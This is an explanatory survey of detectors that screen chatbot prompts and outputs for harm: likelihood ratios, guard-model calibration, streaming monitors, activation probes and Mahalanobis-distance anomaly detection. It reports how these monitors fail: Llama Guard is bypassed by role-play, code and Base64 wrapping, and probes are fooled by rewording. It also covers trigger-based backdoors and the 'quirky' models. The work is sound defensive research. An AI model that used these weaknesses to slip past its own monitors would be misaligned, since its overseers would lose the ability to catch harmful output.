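The method needs only the text, not the chatbot's internal states. Akrout and colleagues say it requires no task-specific training, but fitting the matrices requires labelled safe and unsafe examples. On the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset, the best F1 was 73.8% over all responses and 77.0% for those of at least 150 tokens. Akrout and colleagues give two figures, 80.8% and 86.8%, for a guard model trained on that dataset. On BeaverTails, another safety dataset, the best F1 was 80.0% over all responses and 86.7% for the longer ones, compared with a previous result of up to 87.3%.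 On a smaller synthetic dataset, the best F1 was 83.7% over all responses.

The improvement on longer BeaverTails responses partly reflects a higher share of unsafe responses. With unsafe as the positive class, the reported F1, recall and accuracy imply that about 55% of all test responses were unsafe, compared with 68% of the longer ones. Flagging every response would therefore give an F1 of about 71% on the full set and 81% on the longer responses. The reported scores also imply that the method wrongly flagged roughly 22% of safe responses in the full set and 36% of those among the longer responses. These rates are far too high for a service where harmful outputs are rare, although a different threshold would change the balance between false positives and missed unsafe responses.

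An error difference is equivalent to a log-likelihood ratio under certain conditions. Suppose that each class follows its own fitted matrix plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise must have a mean of zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and in both classes. The starting embedding must also have the same distribution in both. The Gaussian formula then gives

$$\log L = \frac{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{unsafe}}}{2\sigma^2}$$

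The published score takes square roots before subtracting. It has the correct sign, so a threshold of zero gives the same decision as a likelihood ratio of 1, which is the ideal threshold when the classes are equally common and errors cost the same. At other thresholds the two rules can disagree, because

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}} - S_{\text{safe}}}{\sqrt{S_{\text{unsafe}}} + \sqrt{S_{\text{safe}}}}$$

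The denominator grows with length, so the same evidence changes the score of a long response less. To apply a prior of 1 in 10,000 and treat false alarms and misses as equally bad, one would drop the square roots and flag a response when $S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{unsafe}}$ exceeds $18.4\sigma^2$. If the noise varies by direction or class, the errors need different weights, and the formula may need an extra constant for each token.

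Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, analyse this type of detector for correct and hallucinated responses, allowing the noise to differ between the two classes. They prove that two systems can have nearly identical overall distributions of embeddings but move from one embedding to the next in very different ways. A detector that ignores token order would then do little better than chance. They also prove that the error rate of the two-predictor method falls exponentially with the number of tokens if the dynamics are stable and linear and the noise is Gaussian.

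In the hallucination data, the gap between the average score and zero, in standard deviations, grew roughly with the square root of length, as the theory predicts. The benefit of length is less clear in the safety results. On Aegis, the Llama-3 version was correct on 80.3% of all responses and 80.2% of those with at least 150 tokens, so the additional tokens apparently added little independent evidence.

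## Trained classifiers as estimators of the likelihood ratio

A discriminative classifier can estimate the log-likelihood ratio without modeling each class separately. Under ideal conditions, its score equals the log ratio plus a known constant.

### What the logit means

Developers usually train such classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the training examples with text $x$ have the label "harmful", and the classifier gives $x$ a probability $q$ of being harmful. Its average loss on $x$ is

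$$-\eta \log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q)$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $\eta/q = (1-\eta)/(1-q)$, which means $q = \eta$. If 75% of the copies are harmful, an answer of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for an answer of 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5. With enough data and capacity, and training that reaches the minimum, the classifier's output is therefore the posterior probability of harm in the training mix. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives

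$$\log\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \log L(x) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

The left-hand side is the classifier's logit. If half of the training examples are harmful, the last term is zero and the logit equals the log-likelihood ratio. A probability of 0.5 then means a ratio of 1, 0.9 means a ratio of 9, and 0.9999 means a ratio of 9,999. If the training set has ten benign examples for every harmful one, every logit is 2.3 lower than the log-likelihood ratio, and the developer can add 2.3 back before correcting for the prior in deployment.

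The classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating either density because any factor the two densities share cancels. If Faroese is 1,000 times rarer than English among both harmful and benign outputs, writing in Faroese divides both likelihoods by 1,000 and leaves the logit unchanged. For the same reason, the logit does not determine the densities, since many pairs of densities have the same ratio.

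The classifier estimates the likelihood ratio between the harmful and benign distributions in its training set, and these can differ from the distributions in deployment in more than the prior probability of harm. Developers often fill the benign half with borderline material, such as crime fiction and toxicology questions, so that the classifier learns fine distinctions. Suppose that a phrase occurs in 2% of harmful outputs, 0.01% of ordinary benign outputs and 1% of borderline ones. Its likelihood ratio is 200 in ordinary traffic but 2 in the training set. Adding a constant to every logit cannot correct this error, because its size varies from one text to another.

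### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model reads a policy and a conversation, then predicts a label as its next token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to turn this prediction into a probability. One takes the logits of the two label tokens, ignores the rest of the vocabulary and applies the softmax function:

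$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

The labels can also be "yes" and "no", or "harmful" and "unharmful", depending on the guard's instructions. The difference between the two token logits serves as the classifier's logit. If "unsafe" has a logit of 20.4 and "safe" has 18.1, the difference is 2.3, which gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.91. For an ideal guard trained on balanced data, the likelihood ratio is about 10, so if the prior probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, the output is still almost certainly benign.

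Software that keeps only the more probable label in effect fixes the threshold at 0.5. Outputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.9999 both become "unsafe", though their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. A reviewer with 10,000 flagged outputs then cannot read the most suspicious first, and the developer cannot raise the threshold to reduce false positives. Suppose the label catches 95% of harmful outputs with a false positive rate of 1%, but the service needs a false positive rate of 0.0095%. With only labels, the developer would have to discard about 99% of the flags at random, which would also cut the true positive rate to 0.9%. With scores, the developer could discard the least suspicious flags instead.

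### Calibration

A score can rank outputs well and still be wrong as a probability. The usual measure of the second problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability given to the predicted label, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

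If half of the predictions average 95% confidence and 80% of them are correct, while the other half average 65% confidence and 60% of them are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, 10 points.

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge). Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

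Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the text. Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. A score of 0.9 can therefore correspond to different probabilities of harm for different chatbots, so a developer who changes the chatbot should recheck the threshold.

On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Most of that calibration error must come from underconfidence in correct predictions. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most about 13% of predictions were wrong, and overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, so underconfidence must account for at least 21 points.

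Expected calibration error (ECE) has two weaknesses as a guide to moderation. Part of the error can come from a mismatch in the prior, because a guard with an exact likelihood ratio will still look miscalibrated on a benchmark whose share of harmful text differs from that of its training set. ECE can also be low for a useless detector. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that calls every output benign with 99.99% confidence has an ECE of zero.

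#### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$, which the developer chooses to fit a set of labelled examples:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(q)}{T}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5. If training has made every logit twice as large as the true log ratio, $T = 2$ corrects the scores exactly. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of guard models. Training the guards to give consistent scores to texts with the same meaning reduced ECE by about as much or more, and made the guards more robust to rewording.

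Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the scores, so a guard model's AUROC stays the same. If a developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of benign scores, the guard flags the same outputs with or without scaling. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes the same point about a system that sends doubtful image pixels to a person, where a rule based on the ranking selects the same pixels before and after scaling. Calibration matters when the developer uses the probability in a cost calculation or combines it with another detector's probability.

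Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong prior, because that requires adding a constant to the logits and scaling only divides them. Division also doesn't change a logit's sign, so a harmful output that the classifier scored as benign stays on the benign side. With $T = 2$, for example, a logit of −6 becomes −3. A single temperature may also suit some confidence levels better than others, so *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) varies the temperature with the rank of a prediction's confidence.

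Contextual calibration, another method that Liu and colleagues tested, gives the guard an input with no content to measure its bias towards either label. It then corrects the guard's other predictions for that bias, which roughly amounts to shifting the log-odds by a constant. The method needs no labelled examples and worked well for prompts, while temperature scaling was more useful for responses.

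These repairs work only if the error on new text resembles the error the developer measured. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on agent logs and on policies supplied with the input, which most guards are not trained on. Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three test sets.

### Classifiers that read partial outputs

A classifier trained on finished responses can also score unfinished ones, but these differ from the text it was trained on. *From Judgment to Interference* measures how much this mismatch degrades performance and describes the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier trained with a label for every token.

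To get those labels, the researchers first looked for tokens whose likelihood differed most between an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, much as a likelihood-ratio detector would, but they checked the labels by hand and found them unusable. Asking a strong language model to pick out harmful words also failed. They then had a language model label whole sentences, and marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 prompt-response pairs.

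The monitor has a token scorer, which reads the prompt and the response so far, and a second scorer for the complete response, which it uses only in training. An extra term in the loss links the two. A harmful response must contain at least one harmful token, so the term is

$$-\log\big(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\, c_{\text{max}}\big)$$

where $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the score of the whole response and $c_{\text{max}}$ is the highest token score. If the whole response scores 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, it falls to 0.09.

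The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful and for benign responses. All the classifiers use Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size | Ordinary classifier, full response | Ordinary classifier, partial response | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The monitor nearly matched the ordinary classifier's full-response result at the two smaller sizes. It did better than the classifier at 7 billion parameters, but this result is less impressive because the classifier did worse at that size than at 1.5 billion, which suggests a problem with the classifier's training.

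On partial responses, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier caught 98.4% of harmful responses with a precision of 67.9%. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would do almost the same on FineHarm's overall mix, catching 98.8% with a precision of 67.5%. The classifier was probably flagging responses based on the prompt, before the response had shown whether the chatbot would comply.

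The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30%. Requiring ten flagged tokens instead of one to stop a response increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. The delay is small because the monitor checks one token while the chatbot generates the next. At 7 billion parameters, detection took 1.22 milliseconds on average and generation took 1.25. But a monitor as large as the chatbot roughly doubles the computation.

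The 7-billion-parameter monitor wrongly flagged 2.3% of benign responses. These false positives hardly affect its F1 on FineHarm because 44% of that dataset is harmful. But if only 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful, about 0.4% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

### Classifiers that read activations

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He et al., USENIX Security 2026) presents one called Sentinel, which screens prompts before the model starts to answer. For each layer, the researchers train a small neural network on the activation of the prompt's last token, and they keep the layers whose networks separate harmful from benign prompts well. They then remove layers that respond to disguised prompts much like a layer already chosen. A final classifier with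 fewer than five million parameters takes the activations from the remaining five to eight layers as input.

Sentinel took about 50 milliseconds per prompt, and its accuracy, averaged over four test sets, was between 90.5% and 93.7% for six chatbots. On one of those sets, Labelled, which mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, accuracy was about 84% but the AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78. This can happen if most of the examples belong to one class. The AUROC better indicates whether the probe could work at another threshold.

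Sentinel's training data make its scores hard to interpret. The harmful examples are 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images, and the benign examples are 1,000 generated descriptions of scenes at home. By the logit identity, the probe estimates the likelihood ratio between those two kinds of text. It also flagged 91% of a set of jailbreak prompts, so it had learned something that transfers. But that set contains no benign prompts, so a detector that flags anything unlike a home scene would also do well on it. In one chatbot, the two classes were already easy to separate after the first layer, as we would expect if vocabulary were enough to tell them apart.

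Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, use a much broader training set. Their detector, SIREN, works on prompts and responses, and they build it in four steps:

1. Average the activations over all tokens of the text, separately at each layer.
2. Train a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
3. Keep the activation values with the largest weights. With one setting on Llama 3.2 1B, this leaves 571 of 32,706 values.
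4. Multiply the values from each layer by a number that reflects how well that layer's probe did, join them together and train a small neural network on the result.

On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters and takes six hours to train on one A100 GPU. Its average macro F1 over seven benchmarks was 86.7%, compared with 83.4% for a guard model made by fine-tuning all of Qwen3-4B. On Llama 3.2 1B, the scores were 85.7% and 70.7%. No single layer of Qwen3-4B scored above about 79%, and the middle layers scored higher than the last.

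Part of SIREN's lead probably comes from its training data, which included the training portions of the same seven benchmarks. SIREN could therefore learn each benchmark's definition of harm, while the guard models applied their own policies. The results on reasoning traces are better evidence, because SIREN's training data included none. On these traces, its F1 was on average 11.2 points higher than that of guard models with about 8 billion parameters. It also caught more harmful traces during generation than a guard model built for streaming, although SIREN was not trained on partial text.

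Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model needs about four times as much computation as SIREN, because the guard writes out its verdict over several tokens. A developer can get much of that reduction without SIREN by reading the logits of the label tokens directly, which also takes only one run of the guard. SIREN's advantage is larger when the chatbot itself supplies the activations.

### Constitutional Classifiers

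Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented use of trained classifiers in a commercial chatbot. The company writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates training examples from it. In the 2025 paper's automated test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more computation.

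Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses about one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Its probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, so screening alone could reduce computation by a factor of at most 18. The second classifier must therefore also use less than half as much computation per exchange as the large one.

### Where the training data end

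Cross-entropy is an average over training examples. A region of text with no examples adds nothing to it, so two classifiers can have the same loss but completely different outputs in that region. The outputs there depend on the classifier's architecture and the particular training run.

In a simple case, a feature follows a standard normal distribution for benign outputs and the same distribution shifted up by 2 for harmful ones. The log-likelihood ratio is then $2x - 2$, and a linear classifier trained on balanced data will learn it. At $x = 10$, the logit is 18, which corresponds to near-certain harm. But almost no training examples of either class lie near 10, and an output there may be harmless but unusual, such as a poem in Faroese. Separate density models of the two classes would reveal that the output is unfamiliar, since both likelihoods would be tiny. The classifier's logit contains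 only their ratio, so an unfamiliar output can get the same logit as an obvious violation or an obviously safe reply.

Gaps in the data also make it unclear which feature the classifier should use. If every harmful training example is a question that begins "How to" and every benign one is an instruction, the form of the sentence separates the classes as well as the meaning does. A classifier that relies on form can then reach the same cross-entropy as one that relies on meaning.

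Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether this happens to probes on prompts. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last token's activation in the last layer. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one benign and one malicious, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained probes on Alpaca (benign instructions) and BeaverTailsEval (harmful questions) and tested them on three datasets not used in training.

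| Model | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Benign Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

For three of the seven models, the probe flagged a larger share of the benign Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTailsEval in training, the probes caught at most 7.5% of the HarmBench prompts, and with Gemma 3 27B they caught none. Using larger models or reading the first or middle layer instead of the last did not help.

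Wang and colleagues ran a series of controls to look for the cause. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%, when training and test data matched. Surface patterns were therefore enough to separate the datasets, though this does not show that the probes relied on them.

In a more direct control, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to remove the typical form of a malicious request, and the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless in the six cases reported. The meaning had stayed the same, so the change in wording must account for the difference. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions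 with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The models had the information needed for a better answer. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of them answered correctly on at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 99.8% of the benign ones.

These experiments do not show that probes fail in general. Each probe learned from one benign and one malicious dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, so the source of a prompt always revealed its label. As the logit identity predicts, the probe estimated the likelihood ratio between BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca. The cleaned prompts had the form of one class and the content of the other, a combination missing from the training data. The tests used prompts rather than outputs, so they do not directly measure how well probes detect harmful outputs.

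### Broader data and retraining

The obvious remedy is to collect the missing combinations. SIREN's seven training sets contain harmful and benign examples from the same sources, so the source is much less predictive of the label. Its results on reasoning traces suggest that a probe trained this way can transfer to a new kind of text. However, nobody appears to have repeated the bread test on SIREN, so it is unclear how much the probe still depends on wording.

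Pham and colleagues retrained a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to recognize the same harm in different forms. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, a log of an agent using tools and a log of several agents working together. They used three losses. Cross-entropy trains the guard to predict the labels. A contrastive loss pulls together the internal vectors for versions of the same case and pushes apart those for different cases. The third loss compares the guard's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If these are 95% and 60%, the guard is overconfident by 35 points. The loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a service can send doubtful cases to a person.

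On the three test sets with unfamiliar kinds of input, the guard's F1 rose by 45.1 points on average and its ECE fell by 35.4 points. F1 rose by 56.6 points on agent logs, and by 60.5 and 18.3 points on the two sets with supplied policies. On ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by only 0.35 points.

These gains are large partly because the original guard did badly. An improvement of 60.5 points is possible only if the original F1 was below 40%, and flagging every example in an evenly split test set would give 67%. Specialized guards also depended on their training data. A guard built for agent logs scored best on them but was weaker on supplied policies, while one built for policies did well on its own task but failed on agent logs.

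The retrained guard's training data included agent logs in a different format from the test set, so that result shows transfer to a new format more than to a new kind of harm. Its training cases all came from existing safety datasets, and rewriting them would not add a harm that those datasets lack.

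## Gaussian distance from normal activations

A one-class detector needs no examples of harm, unlike a classifier, which learns little about kinds of harm that its training data lack. A common way to build one for a language model is to record the model's activations on benign text and fit a Gaussian, or multivariate bell curve, to them. The detector then scores each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean in units of the data's spread.

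### From density to distance

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, $\mu$ the mean of the benign activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Under the fitted Gaussian,

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every output, so they do not affect the ranking. The first term is half of the squared Mahalanobis distance:

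$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Flagging the outputs with the largest distances is therefore the same as flagging those with the lowest density.

With one coordinate, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several coordinates, correlations can make $D$ rank points in the opposite order from Euclidean distance. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together.

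| Activation | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Benign outputs farther out (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.2 | 12% |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 20 | 1 in 22,000 |

The point (2, 2) is twice as far from the mean as (1, −1) in Euclidean distance, but both coordinates are often high together in benign data. The coordinates of (1, −1) rarely move in opposite directions like this, even though neither value is extreme.

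The benign data have a variance of 1.9 along the line where the coordinates are equal, and 0.1 across it. Mahalanobis distance divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction, which gives 8/1.9 = 4.2 for the first point and 2/0.1 = 20 for the second. It therefore gives the most weight to the directions in which benign activations vary least. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) links the method's success on ordinary image classifiers to these low-variance directions. They were not always informative in networks that learn by comparing distances between examples, so the method's success may not carry over to new architectures.

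If activations with 4,096 coordinates followed a Gaussian, the squared distance of a benign output would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An activation at the mean would have a distance of zero and would not be flagged, although it would lie outside the typical set.

### Estimating the covariance

With 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. If a developer estimates it from 1,000 benign outputs, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions. The matrix then has no inverse, and even a tiny deviation in one of those directions would count as an infinite distance.

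Variance estimates can be inaccurate even when there are more examples than coordinates. If every true variance is 1 and the developer has 8,192 examples with 4,096 coordinates each, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, depending on the direction. The underestimates distort the distance most because it divides by the estimated variances. The squared distances of the training outputs average exactly 4,096, but those of new benign outputs average about 8,200. A threshold based on the training scores would flag nearly every new output, so the developer has to set it using benign outputs not used in the fit.

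The usual remedy is regularisation, which makes the estimate more stable at the cost of some bias. One form, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that gives every direction the average variance $v$:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda v I$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.1. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the ranking approaches the ranking by Euclidean distance.

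A simpler choice is to keep only the 4,096 variances and ignore the correlations. In the two-dimensional example, this gives (2, 2) a squared distance of 8 and (1, −1) a squared distance of 2, so (2, 2) is again wrongly ranked as more anomalous. Another option is to discard the directions in which the benign data do not vary. The covariance matrix can then be inverted, but an anomaly that appears only in a discarded direction does not affect the score.

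### Distances from two classes

With some harmful examples, a developer can fit a second Gaussian and compute a likelihood ratio. Writing $D_B$ and $D_H$ for the distances from the benign and harmful means,

$$\log L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_B^2(x) - D_H^2(x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma_H|}$$

If both classes share one covariance matrix, the last term is zero. Expanding the two squared distances then gives the same quadratic term, $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$, in each, so it cancels. What remains is linear in the activation:

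$$\log L(x) = w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{\top}(\mu_H + \mu_B)$$

This is linear discriminant analysis, which dates to Ronald Fisher's work in 1936. It is a linear probe whose weights come from the class means and the covariance instead of from cross-entropy training. If the shared covariance comes mostly from benign data, the harmful class adds only the 4,096 parameters in its mean. Giving it its own covariance matrix would add another 8.4 million and curve the boundary between the classes.

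If the harmful mean in the two-dimensional example is (1, −1), then $w = (10, -10)$ and $b = -10$. An output at (1, −1) has a log ratio of 10, just above the threshold of 9.2 for a prior of 1 in 10,000 and equal costs. An output at (−1, 1) is equally far from the benign mean, at a squared distance of 20, but its log ratio is −30. The one-class detector would flag this output as very unusual, while the two-class detector would rate it as almost certainly benign. The output is on the opposite side of the benign data from all known harmful outputs, in a region where neither class has many examples.

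### Relative distance and Anthropic's request filter

Jie Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021. The method fits a Gaussian to each class of normal data and a background Gaussian to all the normal data pooled together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance under the class Gaussian minus the squared distance under the background Gaussian. Half of this score is the log ratio of the two Gaussian densities, up to a constant, so the method is similar to subtracting a background model's log-likelihood, but applied to activations.

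Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic adapted this method to detect harmful requests in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had one collection of conversations in which crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks, and another in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to activations from prompts in the first collection alone, then scored unseen prompts from both.

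The helpfulness data had no natural classes, so they simplified the background. They used the same mean $\mu$ but kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The score is high when an activation breaks the correlations found in the helpfulness data. In the two-dimensional example, (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18 and (2, 2) scores 4.2 − 8 = −3.8. However, the score can miss extreme activations that follow those correlations. An activation at (20, 20) is 20 standard deviations from the mean on both coordinates, yet it scores −379, far below any score that a benign output is likely to get.

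In the experiments, the AUROC rose with model size, and in the large models it was highest in the middle layers. It peaked at about 0.85 in the middle layers of a 64-layer model with 52 billion parameters. The simplified relative distance beat the plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size.

Bai and colleagues then added ten harmful prompts, repeated to balance the helpfulness data, and replaced the distance with a linear classifier on the activations. The AUROC rose to 0.94 on the 52-billion-parameter model. It was 0.86 on a four-layer model with only 13 million parameters, so the ten examples made up for that model being 4,000 times smaller.

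Ten examples probably help this much because they roughly indicate which direction matters, whereas irrelevant coordinates dilute a distance, as they do for nearest neighbours. If harm shifted activations by five standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions, the plain Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.58, but a classifier using only that direction would separate the classes almost perfectly.

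Neither result is good enough to filter live traffic. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean catching about 19% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.94 would mean catching about 45%. The two collections also came from different crowdwork tasks, so some of the separation may reflect how people wrote for each task. Bai and colleagues describe harmful prompts as only one kind of text unlike the helpfulness data. They saw this generality as the method's main advantage, with weaker performance on harm specifically as the tradeoff.

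### Inputs unlike both safe and unsafe examples

A guard model can use distance from normal activations to recognise prompts that its training did not prepare it for. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested Llama Guard on disguised requests. The guard blocked 72 of 100 unsafe prompts in plain English. It blocked 50 of the same prompts when they were wrapped in a role-play template, 20 when they were hidden in code, and 12 when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

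AdaptiveGuard is a smaller guard built on GPT-2. Besides classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, it averages the token vectors from its second-to-last layer and measures how far the result lies from the mean of each class, using a shared covariance matrix. It keeps the smaller distance:

$$d_{\min}(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{safe}}(x),\, d_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\big)$$

A prompt is out-of-distribution if this minimum distance exceeds a threshold. At (−1, 1) in the two-dimensional example, the squared distances from the benign and harmful means are 20 and 80. The minimum, 20, is still large, so this rule can flag the activation, which was almost certainly benign according to the linear ratio. An ordinary harmful request close to the harmful mean has a small minimum distance and passes this check, so the guard also needs its classifier.

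The distance check had an F1 of 96.1% on jailbreak prompts that the guard had not seen, with a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%. If the test set were evenly split between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, it would have flagged about 3% of the familiar ones. Training on a separate set of jailbreak prompts helped by pushing the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. Base64 strings and prompts embedded in code look very different from plain English, so they are an easier test than a fluent request about an unfamiliar harm.

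When AdaptiveGuard detects an unfamiliar prompt, it updates itself by fine-tuning a small set of parameters. It took a median of two updates to reach its best defence rate against each new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. After all the updates, its median F1 on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the largest Llama Guard model. The updates need reliable labels, because if a developer labelled every unfamiliar prompt as an attack, the guard could learn to block Faroese after a few requests in that language.

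### Normal outputs from unusual mechanisms

A model can also produce a normal-looking output in an abnormal way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph "airplane". The classifier may have responded to the features of an airplane, or to a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with that label. The output is the same in both cases, so no score based on the output alone could distinguish them.

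In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag such cases from the model's internal activity without requiring anyone to understand the mechanism. A developer collects trusted examples, on which the model is known to work normally, and looks for inputs that the model processes differently. Proponents hope this will eventually help people supervise models on questions too hard for them to check.

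Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with a known anomaly to test this. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a fallible rule when it contained "Bob". Bob's rule for addition accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. His rule for whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere is to answer yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which is wrong for Sydney and right for Tokyo.

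Mallen and colleagues trained the detector using only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict her answers, joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, fitted a Gaussian to these vectors and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. A model with 32 layers gives a vector of 32 numbers, whose covariance matrix has only 528 distinct entries and is much easier to estimate than that of raw activations. They tested whether the score could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

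The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95 and scored close to 1 on most datasets. The weak results came mainly from questions about capitals, science and authors, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

However, AUROC does not address how to choose a threshold. The Gaussian describes easy questions, so Alice's hard questions may also lie outside its normal range. A threshold that passes 99% of her easy questions could flag far more than 1% of her hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

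### Harder tests of the same idea

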